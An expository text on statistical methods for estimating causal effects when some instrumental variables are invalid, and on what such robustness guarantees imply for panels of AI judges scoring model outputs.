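Many of the sets mix valid and invalid instruments, and the ratios within such a set often disagree. Kang and colleagues therefore add a pretest, which checks whether the k ratios in a set differ by more than chance would allow, and drop any set that fails. To keep 95% coverage overall, the analyst can run the pretest at the 1% level and compute 96% intervals for the sets that pass. The pretest then wrongly discards the all-valid set at most 1% of the time, and that set's interval misses β at most 4% of the time, so the chance of either error is at most 5%.

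With unlimited data, the pretest leaves only the values on which at least k ratios agree, as in the last column of the table. At k = 1 there is nothing to test, because a single ratio cannot disagree with itself. For set A, k = 2 and k = 3 both give exactly 1.0. Set C has ratios of 1.0, 1.0, 1.6, 1.6 and 1.6, with the first two valid, so the median and the mode both gave the wrong value, 1.6. With k = 2, the union method returns both 1.0 and 1.6, and these ratios cannot narrow the answer further if we assume only that at least two instruments are valid. In general, at most K/k different values can remain, since each needs its own group of k instruments.

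Pretesting resembles the selection step in the voting method, but a mistake does less harm. If a mildly faulty set passes the pretest, the union still includes the set of valid instruments and is only longer than necessary.

Kang and colleagues simulated 1,000 people and ten strong instruments, and set k at 6. The conventional interval, which relies on all ten instruments being valid, never covered the true effect when at least one was invalid. The table gives results for the union of two-stage least squares intervals, from 1,000 datasets per row.

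| Invalid instruments | Coverage, no pretest (%) | Median length, no pretest | Median length, pretest | Median length, valid set known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 0.238 | 0.258 | 0.105 |
| 1 | 100.0 | 0.500 | 0.242 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 100.0 | 0.912 | 0.222 | 0.117 |
| 3 | 99.3 | 1.390 | 0.194 | 0.126 |
| 4 | 94.2 | 1.878 | 0.155 | 0.136 |

The pretest matters most when four instruments are invalid, where it cuts the median interval length from 1.878 to 0.155. This is close to what an analyst who knew the valid set would get. The pretested interval is longest when every instrument is valid, because nearly all 210 sets of six then pass and the union has to span their slightly different estimates. With four invalid instruments, only one set of six is free of them. The invalid instruments were easy to detect in this simulation because their faults were large and every set of six included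 at least two valid instruments for comparison. Smaller faults would be harder to detect, so the union would be longer.

The Anderson–Rubin test (1949) makes a separate pretest unnecessary. For each candidate value of β, it subtracts β times the exposure from the outcome and checks whether the supposedly valid instruments still predict what is left. If the instruments in a set conflict, no value of β passes and that set adds nothing to the union. But Kang, Cai and Small (2015) show that the test has no power against a wrong value when bias leads every instrument in the set to that same value, which is why 1.6 survives in set C. When k is more than half of K, a set of k instruments can be entirely invalid, and so agree on a wrong value, only if fewer than k of the K instruments are valid.

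The method's other drawback is the amount of computation it can require. Kang and colleagues point out that economists rarely have more than 20 good instruments, and even the worst case with 20 involves 184,756 sets. Genetic studies can have many more instruments. For the 94 variants in Slob and Burgess's study of weight and heart disease, k = 47 would require more than 10<sup>27</sup> intervals.

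### Cholesterol and heart disease

In real data, allowing for even one invalid instrument can widen the confidence interval enough to include zero. Kang and colleagues studied LDL cholesterol and cardiovascular disease in 2,982 people from the long-running American Framingham Heart Study, using ten genetic variants as instruments. Other research had already established that LDL cholesterol raises the risk, so they computed only a lower limit for the effect. One of five versions of the interval just excluded zero with k = 10, but none did with k = 9.

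Their second tool did better with the same data. If the exposure has no effect, a valid instrument has no association with the outcome. The test therefore takes the instrument that seems least associated with the outcome and checks whether even that association is too strong to be chance. The threshold is lower when k is larger, because with more valid instruments, one is more likely to look unassociated by luck. It is 7.4 when k is 10, meaning all the instruments are valid, and 18.2 when k is 1. The observed value was 11.0, enough to reject "no effect" for any k of 4 or more. When Kang and colleagues split the 5% error rate equally between the two tools, the conclusion held for k of 5 or more.

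This second test requires independent instruments and does not estimate the size of the effect. But it shows that the union interval failed to exclude zero at k = 9 partly because of a weakness in the interval itself. A weak result at a given k may be due to the method as much as to the assumption that at least k instruments are valid.

### Multiplying instruments together

Because β may not be identified, the union method returns every value that fits. Sun, Liu and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2023), in *Semiparametric Efficient G-Estimation with Invalid Instrumental Variables*, get a single estimate for any k, even k = 1. They use information that the K ratios leave out, namely how the exposure responds to combinations of instruments.

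Consider two genetic variants, at least one of which is valid. Half the population carries each variant, independently of the other. Each variant alone raises body mass index by 1 unit, but carrying both raises it by 3 units. Each unit of body mass index raises blood pressure by 2 mm Hg. The second variant is invalid because it also raises blood pressure by 5 mm Hg directly. Compared with people who carry neither variant, the averages are as follows.

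| Variants carried | Body mass index | Blood pressure (mm Hg) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 2 |
| Second only | 1 | 7 |
| Both | 3 | 11 |

The ratio estimate is 2.0 for the first variant and 5.3 for the second, and the analyst can't tell from these two numbers which is right. But the table also shows what happens when a person carries both variants. Body mass index rises by 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 unit more than the sum of the separate effects, and blood pressure rises by 11 − 2 − 7 = 2 mm Hg more. Dividing the extra blood pressure by the extra body mass index gives 2.0, the true effect. The second variant's direct effect of 5 mm Hg on blood pressure drops out because it is the same whether or not a person also carries the first variant. If the first variant had been the invalid one, its direct effect would have dropped out in the same way, so the analyst doesn't need to know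 which variant is invalid.

In general form, let μ<sub>1</sub> and μ<sub>2</sub> be the population averages of Z<sub>1</sub> and Z<sub>2</sub>, and let E stand for an average over the population. The method solves

E[(Z<sub>1</sub> − μ<sub>1</sub>)(Z<sub>2</sub> − μ<sub>2</sub>)(Y − βD)] = 0.

Suppose Z<sub>1</sub> is valid. At the true β, the remainder Y − βD may depend on Z<sub>2</sub> in any way, but on average it does not depend on Z<sub>1</sub>. Among people who share a value of Z<sub>2</sub>, Z<sub>1</sub> − μ<sub>1</sub> averages zero because the instruments are independent, and so the product (Z<sub>1</sub> − μ<sub>1</sub>)(Z<sub>2</sub> − μ<sub>2</sub>)(Y − βD) also averages zero. This holds for every value of Z<sub>2</sub>, so the overall average is zero too. If Z<sub>2</sub> is the valid one, the same argument works with the roles exchanged. Either instrument might be the invalid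 one, so neither Z<sub>1</sub> − μ<sub>1</sub> nor Z<sub>2</sub> − μ<sub>2</sub> is safe to use alone, but their product is certain to include a valid one.

For larger K, counting shows which products of centred instruments are safe. If at least k of the K instruments are valid, at most K − k are invalid, so any group of K − k + 1 includes at least one valid instrument. Every product of K − k + 1 or more centred instruments is therefore safe. With K = 5 and k = 2, the safe products are the five that combine four instruments and the one that combines all five. The analyst then runs two-stage least squares with these products in place of the original instruments, first predicting the exposure from them and then regressing the outcome on the prediction.

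### What the products require

The exposure must respond to the products. If carrying both variants had raised body mass index by exactly 2 units, the extra amount would have been zero for both weight and blood pressure, and the estimate would have been 0/0. This condition replaces the ordinary relevance condition, and it becomes harder to satisfy as k falls. The method can use each instrument's own effect on the exposure when k = K, but once k falls to K − 1 it can use only the effects of products. The analyst can check in the data whether the exposure responds to them.

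Lowering k can also reduce precision, for the same reason. Every product that is safe for a given k is also safe for a larger k, which adds others. Sun and colleagues prove that lowering k therefore never improves the best achievable variance.

The instruments must also be independent, but Sun and colleagues relax this requirement by weighting people. Suppose half the population carries each of two variants, but 40% of people carry both, 40% carry neither, and 10% carry each one alone. If the variants were independent, each of the four groups would hold 25%. Weighting people in the larger groups by 0.25/0.40 = 0.625 and those in the smaller groups by 0.25/0.10 = 2.5 recreates the independent case. With many instruments, however, the analyst has to estimate how common every combination is. Geneticists usually avoid this problem by choosing variants that are nearly uncorrelated.

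The product method can still give the correct estimate with fewer than k valid instruments. Suppose the first variant in the example also has a forbidden effect, of 3 mm Hg, so that neither variant is valid. Blood pressure in the four groups is then 0, 5, 7 and 14, so the extra amount is still 14 − 5 − 7 = 2 and the estimate is still correct. The method fails only if the forbidden effects reinforce each other. If carrying both variants raised blood pressure by a further 4 mm Hg through some direct route, the estimate would be 6. The method therefore requires that no forbidden effect depend on K − k + 1 or more instruments acting together, and having k valid instruments guarantees this.

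### A simulation in which voting fails

In the 2021 preprint of their paper, Sun and colleagues tested the method in a situation like set C. They simulated five instruments, two valid and three with the same direct effect on the outcome, so that both the majority and the plurality rule fail. They set the true effect at 1 and k at 2, and compared the results with those of the voting method of Guo, Kang and colleagues.

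| | Products, 10,000 people | Voting, 10,000 people | Products, 50,000 people | Voting, 50,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the 95% interval | 93.3% | 0.0% | 93.3% | 0.0% |
| Bias | 0.032 | 0.035 | 0.017 | 0.035 |
| Standard deviation of estimates | 0.057 | 0.003 | 0.043 | 0.002 |

The voting method's interval never contained the true effect in 1,000 datasets, while the product method's did so about as often as it should. But voting had the smaller typical error at both sample sizes (about 0.035, against 0.065 and 0.046), because the three faulty instruments were only slightly wrong. With 10,000 people, the two methods had almost the same bias, and the product method's estimates varied about 20 times as much. The product method's advantages are an interval wide enough to reflect what the data can support and a bias that shrinks as the sample grows.

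The product method was also less precise when voting worked. With three valid instruments and 10,000 people, both methods had coverage near 95%, but the standard deviation was 0.019 for the product method and 0.003 for voting.

The simulation favoured products in two ways. First, the exposure depended on every combination of instruments, with coefficients as large as those of the individual instruments. Sun and colleagues report that coverage also held up when some combinations had no effect. Second, the forbidden effects were additive, so the products would have been valid instruments even if all five original instruments had been invalid. The results confirm that the estimator works when its conditions hold, but they don't test how much its performance depends on choosing k correctly.

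### Body mass index and blood pressure

Sun and colleagues then applied the method to 292,757 participants in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, using ten variants linked to body mass index. The table shows the estimated rise in blood pressure per unit of body mass index, in mm Hg, with standard errors in brackets.

| k | Smallest safe product | Number of products | Diastolic | Systolic |
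|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Single variants | 1,023 | 0.349 (0.048) | 0.496 (0.090) |
| 8 | Three variants | 968 | 0.363 (0.048) | 0.530 (0.090) |
| 6 | Five variants | 638 | 0.410 (0.071) | 0.523 (0.135) |
| 4 | Seven variants | 176 | 0.649 (0.147) | 0.543 (0.296) |

The estimate for systolic blood pressure barely changes, but its standard error more than triples. The estimate for diastolic pressure nearly doubles. Sun and colleagues report no results for k of 3 or less, because the products then no longer predict body mass index better than chance, and weak instruments make the estimates unreliable.

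In the diastolic column, a formal test found that the estimates at k = 8 and k = 10 differed significantly from the one at k = 4. This could mean that some variants are invalid and that the k = 4 estimate is free of their influence, and Sun and colleagues suggest that this estimate may be the most reliable. But it depends entirely on how body weight responds to combinations of seven or more variants. The 176 products representing these combinations need an F statistic (a measure of how well they jointly predict the exposure) of only about 1.2 to pass the test for weak instruments, whereas economists often look for at least 10. Below that level, two-stage least squares moves toward the result of an ordinary regression, which hidden causes distort.

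The standard errors at k = 8 are also suspiciously small. They are the same as at k = 10, even though the analysis has discarded every variant's own effect on weight. In a sample of this size, 968 irrelevant products would explain about 0.33% of the variation in body mass index by chance, while the ten variants explain about 0.5%. Some of the apparent precision may therefore come from fitting noise.

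A second analysis of the data is another reason for caution. In their 2024 review, Kang and colleagues applied both methods to systolic blood pressure, with the same number of people and ten variants chosen in the same way.

| Method | k = 6 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Union interval | −0.799 to 1.271 | Includes zero |
| Product method, 2024 review | −0.574 to 0.686 | 0.174 to 0.646 |
| Product method, 2021 preprint | 0.26 to 0.79 | 0.35 to 0.71 |

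The last row follows from the preprint's estimates and standard errors. At k = 6, one of the two product-method analyses shows a clear effect, but the other's interval includes zero. Both make the same assumption, so the difference must come from how the researchers carried out the analyses, and neither interval is strong evidence on its own. Almost all the other methods in the review indicated a positive effect.

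### Where k comes from

Neither method estimates k. Kang and colleagues suggest that a genetic epidemiologist could choose it using their expertise and earlier genome-wide studies, which may show that certain variants affect other traits. They might choose a k close to K if they know what most of the variants do, but would choose a low k if they have little idea.

The 95% guarantee holds only if at least k instruments are valid, and the method does not estimate how likely that is. An analyst who is 70% sure that at least six of ten variants are valid can count on the union interval covering the truth only about two-thirds of the time (0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665), though the actual coverage may be higher.

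The chance that at least k variants are valid depends on whether faults occur independently. If each of ten variants has an 80% chance of being valid and faults are independent, lowering k from 8 to 6 raises the chance that the assumption holds from 68% to 97%. But if the ten variants are all valid or all invalid together, the chance is 80% for every k from 1 to 10. Lowering k then widens the interval without making the conclusion any safer.

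Many analysts will have no firm belief about k. Both groups of researchers suggest treating it as a sensitivity parameter, by repeating the analysis for a range of values and reporting all the results. Readers can then judge for themselves how many instruments are likely to be valid. A useful summary is the smallest k at which the conclusion still holds, which was 5 in the cholesterol study. A conclusion that holds at k = 1 requires only one instrument to be valid, and it can be any of them.

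With the union interval, an analyst can try several values of k to find this tipping point and still keep the error rate at or below 5%, as long as each interval contains the intervals for larger k. Suppose the analyst concludes that "if at least five instruments are valid, the effect is not zero". For this to be false, the effect must be zero and the true number of valid instruments, say seven, must be at least five. The interval at k = 7 lies inside the one at k = 5, so it must also exclude zero. But k = 7 is a correct assumption, so its interval wrongly excludes zero at most 5% of the time. This argument doesn't apply if the analyst picks the k with the most attractive interval and reports it as if it had been the only choice.

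### A belief about k and a finding about k

As with the majority rule, data can show that k is too high but not that it is low enough. If the pretest rejects every set of k instruments, then fewer than k are valid, or the pretest rejected valid instruments by chance, or the model is wrong in some other way, for instance because the valid instruments don't all share a single effect.

Set C passes the pretest at k = 3, and the union method then returns only 1.6, which is wrong, whereas k = 2 would have kept 1.0 as well. The danger is that someone runs a voting procedure first, finds that it accepts three instruments, and then sets k = 3 in the union method. The result would seem to need neither a majority nor a plurality, but it would depend on the same plurality rule that voting uses.

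Selection methods also disagree about how many instruments are valid. In the 2024 review, three of them rejected one, two and three of the ten blood-pressure variants. All three rejected one particular variant, which is a good reason for a biologist to look into it. But each method relies on the majority or plurality rule to decide which variants are invalid, so their counts of seven to nine valid variants cannot independently justify setting k at 6. The analyst needs evidence from outside these data to justify that choice, such as knowledge of what the variants do.

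### Allowing for small faults

Both methods count an instrument as valid only if its forbidden effect is exactly zero. *BudgetIV* (Penn, Gunderson and colleagues, 2024) replaces this single count with "budgets", which limit how many instruments may have violations above stated thresholds. Its algorithm returns every effect consistent with the budgets, and these effects may form several separate ranges.

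Slightly loosening the definition of "valid" can create a second answer far from the first. Set B has ratios of 1.0, 1.0, 1.4, 1.7 and 1.9. If two instruments must be exactly valid, the only possible effect is 1.0. If two instruments need only have ratios within 0.12 of the true effect, the effect could be anywhere from 0.88 to 1.12 or from 1.78 to 1.82, because values in the second range are within 0.12 of both 1.7 and 1.9. The analyst then has to justify in advance both the number of valid instruments and the size of the error that still counts as valid. Computation can also be difficult. Penn and colleagues prove that finding the exact set is NP-hard in one version of the problem, which means that no known algorithm can do it efficiently as the number of instruments, thresholds and effects grows.

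## Which of these guarantees hold for a panel of judges?

Methods for invalid instruments work because each instrument's ratio settles on a fixed value as data accumulate. Judges' scores do the same when the goal is an average over many items, such as one model's win rate, but not when the goal is a verdict on a single item. To see why, write judge j's score for item i as

s<sub>ij</sub> = q<sub>i</sub> + b<sub>j</sub> + e<sub>ij</sub>.

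This model adds noise, e<sub>ij</sub>, to the first section's sum of quality and bias. The noise averages to zero over many items. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) uses almost the same model, except that a judge's bias may change from one prompt to the next.

Fixed biases can be large. Sunkavalli (*LLM Judges as Raters*, 2026) had 12 models score 977 Portuguese-language school essays on a scale from 0 to 1000. The harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on average, although all 12 correlated similarly with human scores (0.47 to 0.56). Correlation cannot detect such a gap, because adding 200 points to all of a judge's scores leaves the correlation unchanged. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), three judges gave the same material pass rates of 63.5%, 53.6% and 41.7%.

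Some of the noise changes from run to run. The rest is the judge's stable reaction to a particular item, such as a repeated misreading. Repeat runs, however many, don't remove this part or the fixed bias.

A judge's bias can also depend on the quality of the answer. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, give each judge a slope as well as an offset. Suppose a judge's average score is 3 + 0.5q for answers that deserve a score of q. On average, the judge is correct for answers that deserve a 6, one point too generous to those that deserve a 4, and two points too harsh on those that deserve a 10. Afrin and Shihab deal with this by using separate calibration data to put all judges on a common scale before combining their scores. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that the steps on a 1–10 scale need not be equal, and that treating them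 as equal causes errors that more data cannot fix.

### Estimating an average

Judge j's average score over n items is the average quality, plus the judge's bias b<sub>j</sub>, plus the average noise, whose standard deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the noise on one item has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average noise over 900 items has a standard deviation of 0.05 points. With enough items, each judge's average approaches the average quality plus b<sub>j</sub>, just as each instrument's ratio approaches β + π<sub>j</sub>/γ<sub>j</sub>. If trusted judges had no bias at all, the proofs for the majority rule, the plurality rule and the union over sets of k would apply unchanged.

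Real trusted judges are unbiased only to within some tolerance τ, so the guarantees become approximate. With a trusted majority and plenty of items, the median of the judges' averages is within τ of the truth (the next subsection gives the proof). The mode, taken as the centre of the interval of width 2τ that contains the most judges' averages, can be off by up to 2τ. This bound holds if at least k judges are trusted and no interval of that width contains k or more untrusted judges. The interval centred on the truth contains all the trusted judges, so the interval with the most judges contains at least k, and at least one of them must be trusted. That judge is within τ of the truth, and the centre of the interval is within τ of that judge.

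Which bias matters depends on what the analyst wants to estimate. If the same judges score two models, a judge who is 100 points too harsh on both still gets the difference between them right, but a judge who favours one model gets it wrong. If different judges score different models, harshness matters too, because a weaker model can outscore a stronger one if its judge is more lenient.

For yes-or-no verdicts, even a judge with stable habits can have a different bias for each model. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, asked 14 models to check AI-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most of them approved over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Let g be the true share of valid outputs, v<sup>+</sup> the share of valid outputs that a judge approves, and v<sup>−</sup> the share of invalid outputs that it rejects. The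 judge's approval rate is then

g·v<sup>+</sup> + (1 − g)(1 − v<sup>−</sup>).

A judge with v<sup>+</sup> = 0.96 and v<sup>−</sup> = 0.25 approves 94.5% of outputs from a model whose outputs are 93% valid, which is only 1.5 points too high. For a weaker model whose outputs are 50% valid, it approves 85.5%. With a tolerance of two points, this judge would count as trusted for the stronger model but not for the weaker one, and it would shrink the apparent gap between them from 43 points to 9.

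Solving the formula for g corrects the approval rate if the analyst knows v<sup>+</sup> and v<sup>−</sup>. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* estimates both from human-labeled items. The correction divides by v<sup>+</sup> + v<sup>−</sup> − 1, which is 0.21 for this judge, so it magnifies any sampling error in the approval rate almost fivefold. Weak instruments also magnify sampling error because the estimator divides by a small number.

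Collecting more verdicts does not separate quality from bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examines a common correction for pairwise comparisons. The correction adds a term for a feature, such as length, to the model that turns wins into quality scores. In 48 real pools of judges, every value of that term fitted the data equally well, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons did not help. The correction therefore relies on a prior assumption that quality is unrelated to the feature. It improved rankings on one dataset and made them worse on two others, where that assumption was further from the truth.

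### What sorting the scores guarantees

We derived the results in this subsection and the next two for AI judges by simple counting. Suppose at least k of K judges are trusted, and k is more than K/2. If we drop the K − k lowest and the K − k highest scores, every remaining score lies between the lowest and highest trusted scores.

As in the product method, the proof uses the fact that any group of K − k + 1 judges includes at least one trusted judge. The lowest score that survives the trimming and the K − k scores below it come from such a group, so at least one trusted score is no higher than the lowest survivor. By the same argument, at least one trusted score is no lower than the highest survivor.

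Trimming never removes the median, because it drops equal numbers of scores from both ends and leaves 2k − K. If every trusted score is within τ of the truth, so is the median. To use the median, the analyst needs to know only that a majority of the judges are trusted, while a trimmed mean requires a decision about how many scores to drop. The argument uses only the order of the scores, so the steps on the scale need not be equal, but a 7 must mean the same thing to every trusted judge.

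In the example from the first section, seven judges gave scores of 5.8, 6.0, 6.1, 6.2, 8.4, 8.5 and 9.0. With k = 4, trimming leaves only the median, 6.2. With k = 5, it leaves 6.1, 6.2 and 8.4. Each remaining score is an estimate that is safe to use if the assumption is true, so a stronger assumption leaves more of them. Together they are not a confidence interval. For both 6.1 and 8.4 to be within τ of the truth, τ must be at least 1.15. An analyst who set τ at 0.5 would therefore learn that fewer than five judges are trusted on this item.

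As with instruments, scores can show that k is too high but never that it is low enough. Afrin and Shihab give a short proof that applies even when all the judges agree perfectly. If we add any amount to an answer's quality and subtract the same amount from every judge's error, the scores don't change, so they cannot reveal an error that all the judges share.

Panels that score several qualities at once need a different calculation. Acharya and colleagues use the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the judges' scores. If a share α of the judges is untrusted and the others all lie within distance r of the truth, the geometric median is within

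r(1 − α)/√(1 − 2α)

of the truth. For seven judges this is 1.01r with one untrusted judge, 1.09r with two and 1.51r with three. The bound grows without limit as α approaches one half. For a given α and r, it is no better for a large panel than for a small one.

### Approval thresholds

Many panels vote yes or no, for example on whether an answer is correct. Suppose the trusted judges always vote correctly, and the panel approves an answer if at least t judges approve it.

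Only untrusted judges can vote for a bad answer, and there are at most K − k of them, so setting t to K − k + 1 or higher prevents false approvals. A good answer always gets at least k votes, so setting t to k or lower prevents false rejections. A single threshold can prevent both errors only if K − k + 1 is no more than k, which means that more than half of the judges are trusted. The table applies this to seven judges.

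| Trusted judges (at least) | Thresholds with no false approvals | Thresholds with no false rejections | Thresholds with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 or 7 | 1 or 2 | None |
| 3 | 5 to 7 | 1 to 3 | None |
| 4 | 4 to 7 | 1 to 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 to 7 | 1 to 5 | 3 to 5 |
| 6 | 2 to 7 | 1 to 6 | 2 to 6 |

With only two trusted judges, a panel can still approve safely by requiring six votes, but it will reject many good answers because any two untrusted judges can block one. A panel that can leave cases open does better. Its automatic decisions cannot be wrong if it approves answers with six or more votes, rejects those with one or none, and sends the rest to a human.

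If judges are better at avoiding one kind of mistake than the other, as Jain and colleagues found, the two kinds need separate counts. Of K judges, let k<sub>G</sub> be the number who reliably approve good answers and k<sub>B</sub> the number who reliably reject bad ones. The panel avoids both mistakes if the number of approvals it requires is from K − k<sub>B</sub> + 1 to k<sub>G</sub>. With 14 judges, k<sub>G</sub> = 12 and k<sub>B</sub> = 4, the safe thresholds are 11 and 12. A simple majority of 8 could let bad answers through.

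Jain and colleagues tested a rule of this kind, in which any four of the 14 judges could veto a piece of feedback. If all 14 reply, the rule requires 11 approvals. It caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote. This is still far from a guarantee, because most of the invalid feedback drew objections from fewer than four judges. The threshold of four also came from human labels, not from a prior count of trusted judges.

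Even so, the veto gave good estimates of each model's share of valid feedback, because its wrong rejections and wrong approvals largely cancelled out. After the researchers repaired badly formatted replies, its largest error across six models was 2.8 percentage points, against 4.8 for the majority vote. About 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, and the veto approved 95.5% of the valid feedback. It wrongly rejected about 4.2% of all feedback and wrongly approved about 5.2%, for a net error of one point. A developer could use these estimates to choose between models, but the panel would have given students little protection from invalid feedback, since it approved most of it.

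### When only a minority is trusted

When k is at most K/2, no rule can always return one correct score, because two groups of k judges may each agree on a different value. The analyst can instead list every value that at least k judges support. If trusted scores are again assumed to be within 0.5 of the truth, k = 4 gives the single range 5.7 to 6.3 in the seven-judge example. With k = 3 there are two ranges, 5.6 to 6.5 and 8.5 to 8.9, and the true quality is in one of these ranges if at least three judges are trusted.

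As with instruments, at most K/k separate answers can survive, so with seven judges and k = 3, at most two can. With a tolerance of τ, answers count as separate if they are more than 2τ apart.

Computer scientists call the general version of this idea list-decodable learning. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) considers a dataset in which only a fraction α of the points are genuine and the rest may be anything. Even when α is one half or less, an algorithm can often return a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. In favourable cases, the list contains about 1/α answers. This works because false points that resemble the genuine ones have little effect on the answer, and any that could change it a lot are far enough away to form a separate cluster.

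We can then use an anchor, a source of truth outside the panel such as expert labels, to pick the right answer from the list. Charikar and colleagues expect the number of verified points needed to grow only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so a longer list requires few extra points. Candidates that are closer together require more. If one group of judges puts a model's win rate at 60% and another puts it at 75%, about 100 expert verdicts are enough to choose between them with a 5% chance of error, whichever group is right.

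*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) deals with raters directly. In its setup, a manager wants to find the best items in a large collection using many human raters, of whom only a minority may be reliable and the rest may collude. Reliable raters should roughly agree on the ranking, so they form one large cluster. If they make up a fraction α of all raters, there can be at most 1/α clusters of that size. The manager rates a few items personally and chooses the cluster that best agrees with those ratings. The number of items the manager must rate does not grow with the size of the collection, and reliable raters may differ in harshness as long as they rank items similarly.

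The problem in that paper is hard mostly because each person rates only a few items, so two raters seldom have any in common. AI judges can all score every item, which makes groups much easier to find. But the theory assumes many raters who make independent errors, and a panel may have only seven judges. The argument for a list followed by a few outside checks still applies, but the error rates proved for large crowds do not.

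### Noise and the bare majority

So far we have assumed that trusted judges always vote correctly. In practice they make mistakes, and a panel that also contains biased members can tolerate few of them. Suppose that each trusted judge in a panel of seven is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. The second column of the table shows how often the majority is right if the remaining judges are always wrong, and the third shows how often it is right if they guess at random. For numerical scores, the last column gives the typical (root-mean-square) error of the median when trusted scores have bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 1 and every untrusted score is far too high.

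| Trusted judges | Majority right, others always wrong | Majority right, others guessing | Typical error of the median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 94% | 1.25 |
| 5 | 92% | 98% | 0.75 |
| 6 | 98% | 99% | 0.54 |
| 7 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 0.46 |

A single trusted judge would give the right verdict 90% of the time, and its scores would have a typical error of 1. A panel of four trusted judges and three that are always wrong does worse on both counts. The correct side wins only if all four trusted judges are right, which has a 66% chance (0.9<sup>4</sup>). The median score is the highest of the four trusted scores, which is 1.03 too high on average. But the analyst doesn't know which judge to pick, and choosing one of the seven at random would give the right verdict only 51% of the time.

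If trusted judges hold only a bare majority, adding judges makes the panel less accurate. Suppose trusted judges are right with probability p and the others are always wrong. With seven trusted judges out of 13, all seven have to be right, which happens 48% of the time when p = 0.9. A large panel needs a trusted share above 1/(2p), which is 56% for p = 0.9 and 71% for p = 0.7. The majority rule's threshold of one half applies only if trusted judges never make mistakes.

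The high figures in the lower rows depend on judges making independent mistakes. Real judges tend to be wrong about the same items, and in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* the best single judge outperformed the whole panel. Ba and colleagues report that majority votes by panels of 5 to 17 judges were wrong on 19% to 37% of items across five benchmarks. Their method ranks verdicts by risk without labels, based on how uncertain the panel is, how well each judge's verdict fits the others', and how far verdicts shift when the answers swap places or the instructions change. Among the half of the items ranked safest, 6% to 24% of the verdicts were still wrong.

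Noise also affects the order in which an analyst should combine the scores. Suppose a panel has four trusted judges and three that score far too high. If the analyst takes the panel's median for each item and then averages the medians, the error is 1.03 standard deviations however many items there are. If the analyst instead averages each judge's scores and then takes the median of those averages, the averaging reduces the noise first, so with 400 items the error is about 0.05 standard deviations.

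The same applies to win rates. Suppose a model truly wins 80% of its comparisons, four judges are right 90% of the time, and three are always wrong. Taking a majority vote on each comparison and counting the wins gives a win rate of 59%. The median of the seven judges' separate win rates is close to 74%, as is the win rate from each of the four better judges. The median is still about six points too low because those four judges make random mistakes, which an analyst who knows their accuracy can correct for.

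### Judges who disagree about what is good

Invalid-instrument methods assume that all valid instruments estimate the same effect. The equivalent assumption for judges is that each item has one true quality. This is reasonable for a sum or a test of computer code, but less so for two good answers with different strengths.

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected verdicts from 21 judges on 50,013 pairs of answers. They also asked each judge to compare the answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity or detail. When two judges preferred different answers, they still agreed 85.9% of the time about which answer had more of a given attribute. This figure excludes two judges whose attribute verdicts depended heavily on the order of the answers. For one pair of home-workout plans, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which was better. All 19 found one plan more specific, and all 18 who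 gave a consistent answer about insight found the other plan more insightful.

The judges differed in how much weight they gave to each attribute. When Cao and colleagues estimated these weights from separate halves of the data, each judge's weights were nearly the same in both halves (reliability of at least 0.91), but the average correlation between different judges' weights was only about 0.6. These differences are too consistent to be noise, and they are not obviously bias. If four judges value detail and three value brevity, the median and the mode reflect the preference of the four, and the other three look untrustworthy even if they read every answer correctly.

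Some disagreement between judges is still error. When judges chose different winners, their agreement fell to 64.2% on factual accuracy and 66.0% on whether the final answer was correct. When two judges disagree on questions like these, one of them will often be wrong.

People disagree in similar ways. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found in *Diverging Preferences* (2024) that most disagreements between human annotators came from causes such as vague instructions or a taste for one style of answer. Human labels can therefore hide the problem instead of solving it. According to *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), pooling the ratings of people who disagree often makes AI judges appear to match or surpass humans.

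One remedy is to state the standard before counting any judge as trusted. We might then trust a judge to say whether an answer is correct but not whether it is better. Another is to ask the panel about each attribute and choose the weights separately. Cao and colleagues kept the judges' attribute verdicts and fitted new weights to labels that reflected a chosen standard. Average agreement with those labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0% on new items, and all 21 judges improved. Having the panel vote on each attribute would be closer to the instrumental-variable setting than having it vote on the overall winner, because the judges would at least be answering the same question.

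Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, suggest letting raters mark every answer they find reasonable. Otherwise, a rater who accepts both "toxic" and "not toxic" for an ambiguous comment has to pick one, and that arbitrary choice could be mistaken for a real preference. In their study of toxicity ratings, the judge chosen for its agreement with such forced choices performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for ambiguity. Applying the approval thresholds above to each option separately would let a panel accept both labels, one or neither.

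### The mode and the product method

With only two options, taking the mode of the judges' answers is the same as taking a majority vote, so the plurality and majority rules are identical. All the judges who are wrong about an item must give the same wrong answer, so the correct answer gets the most votes only if it gets a majority.

The mode has an advantage when there are more options. Suppose three of seven judges pick the correct answer from a list of five, and the other four choose among the wrong answers at random. The correct answer wins outright about 80% of the time, even though most of the judges are wrong. This depends on the mistakes being scattered. If three of the four wrong judges choose the same tempting answer, the vote is tied, and if all four do, the wrong answer wins. Averages of yes-or-no verdicts can also form clusters, because a judge's win rate can take many values.

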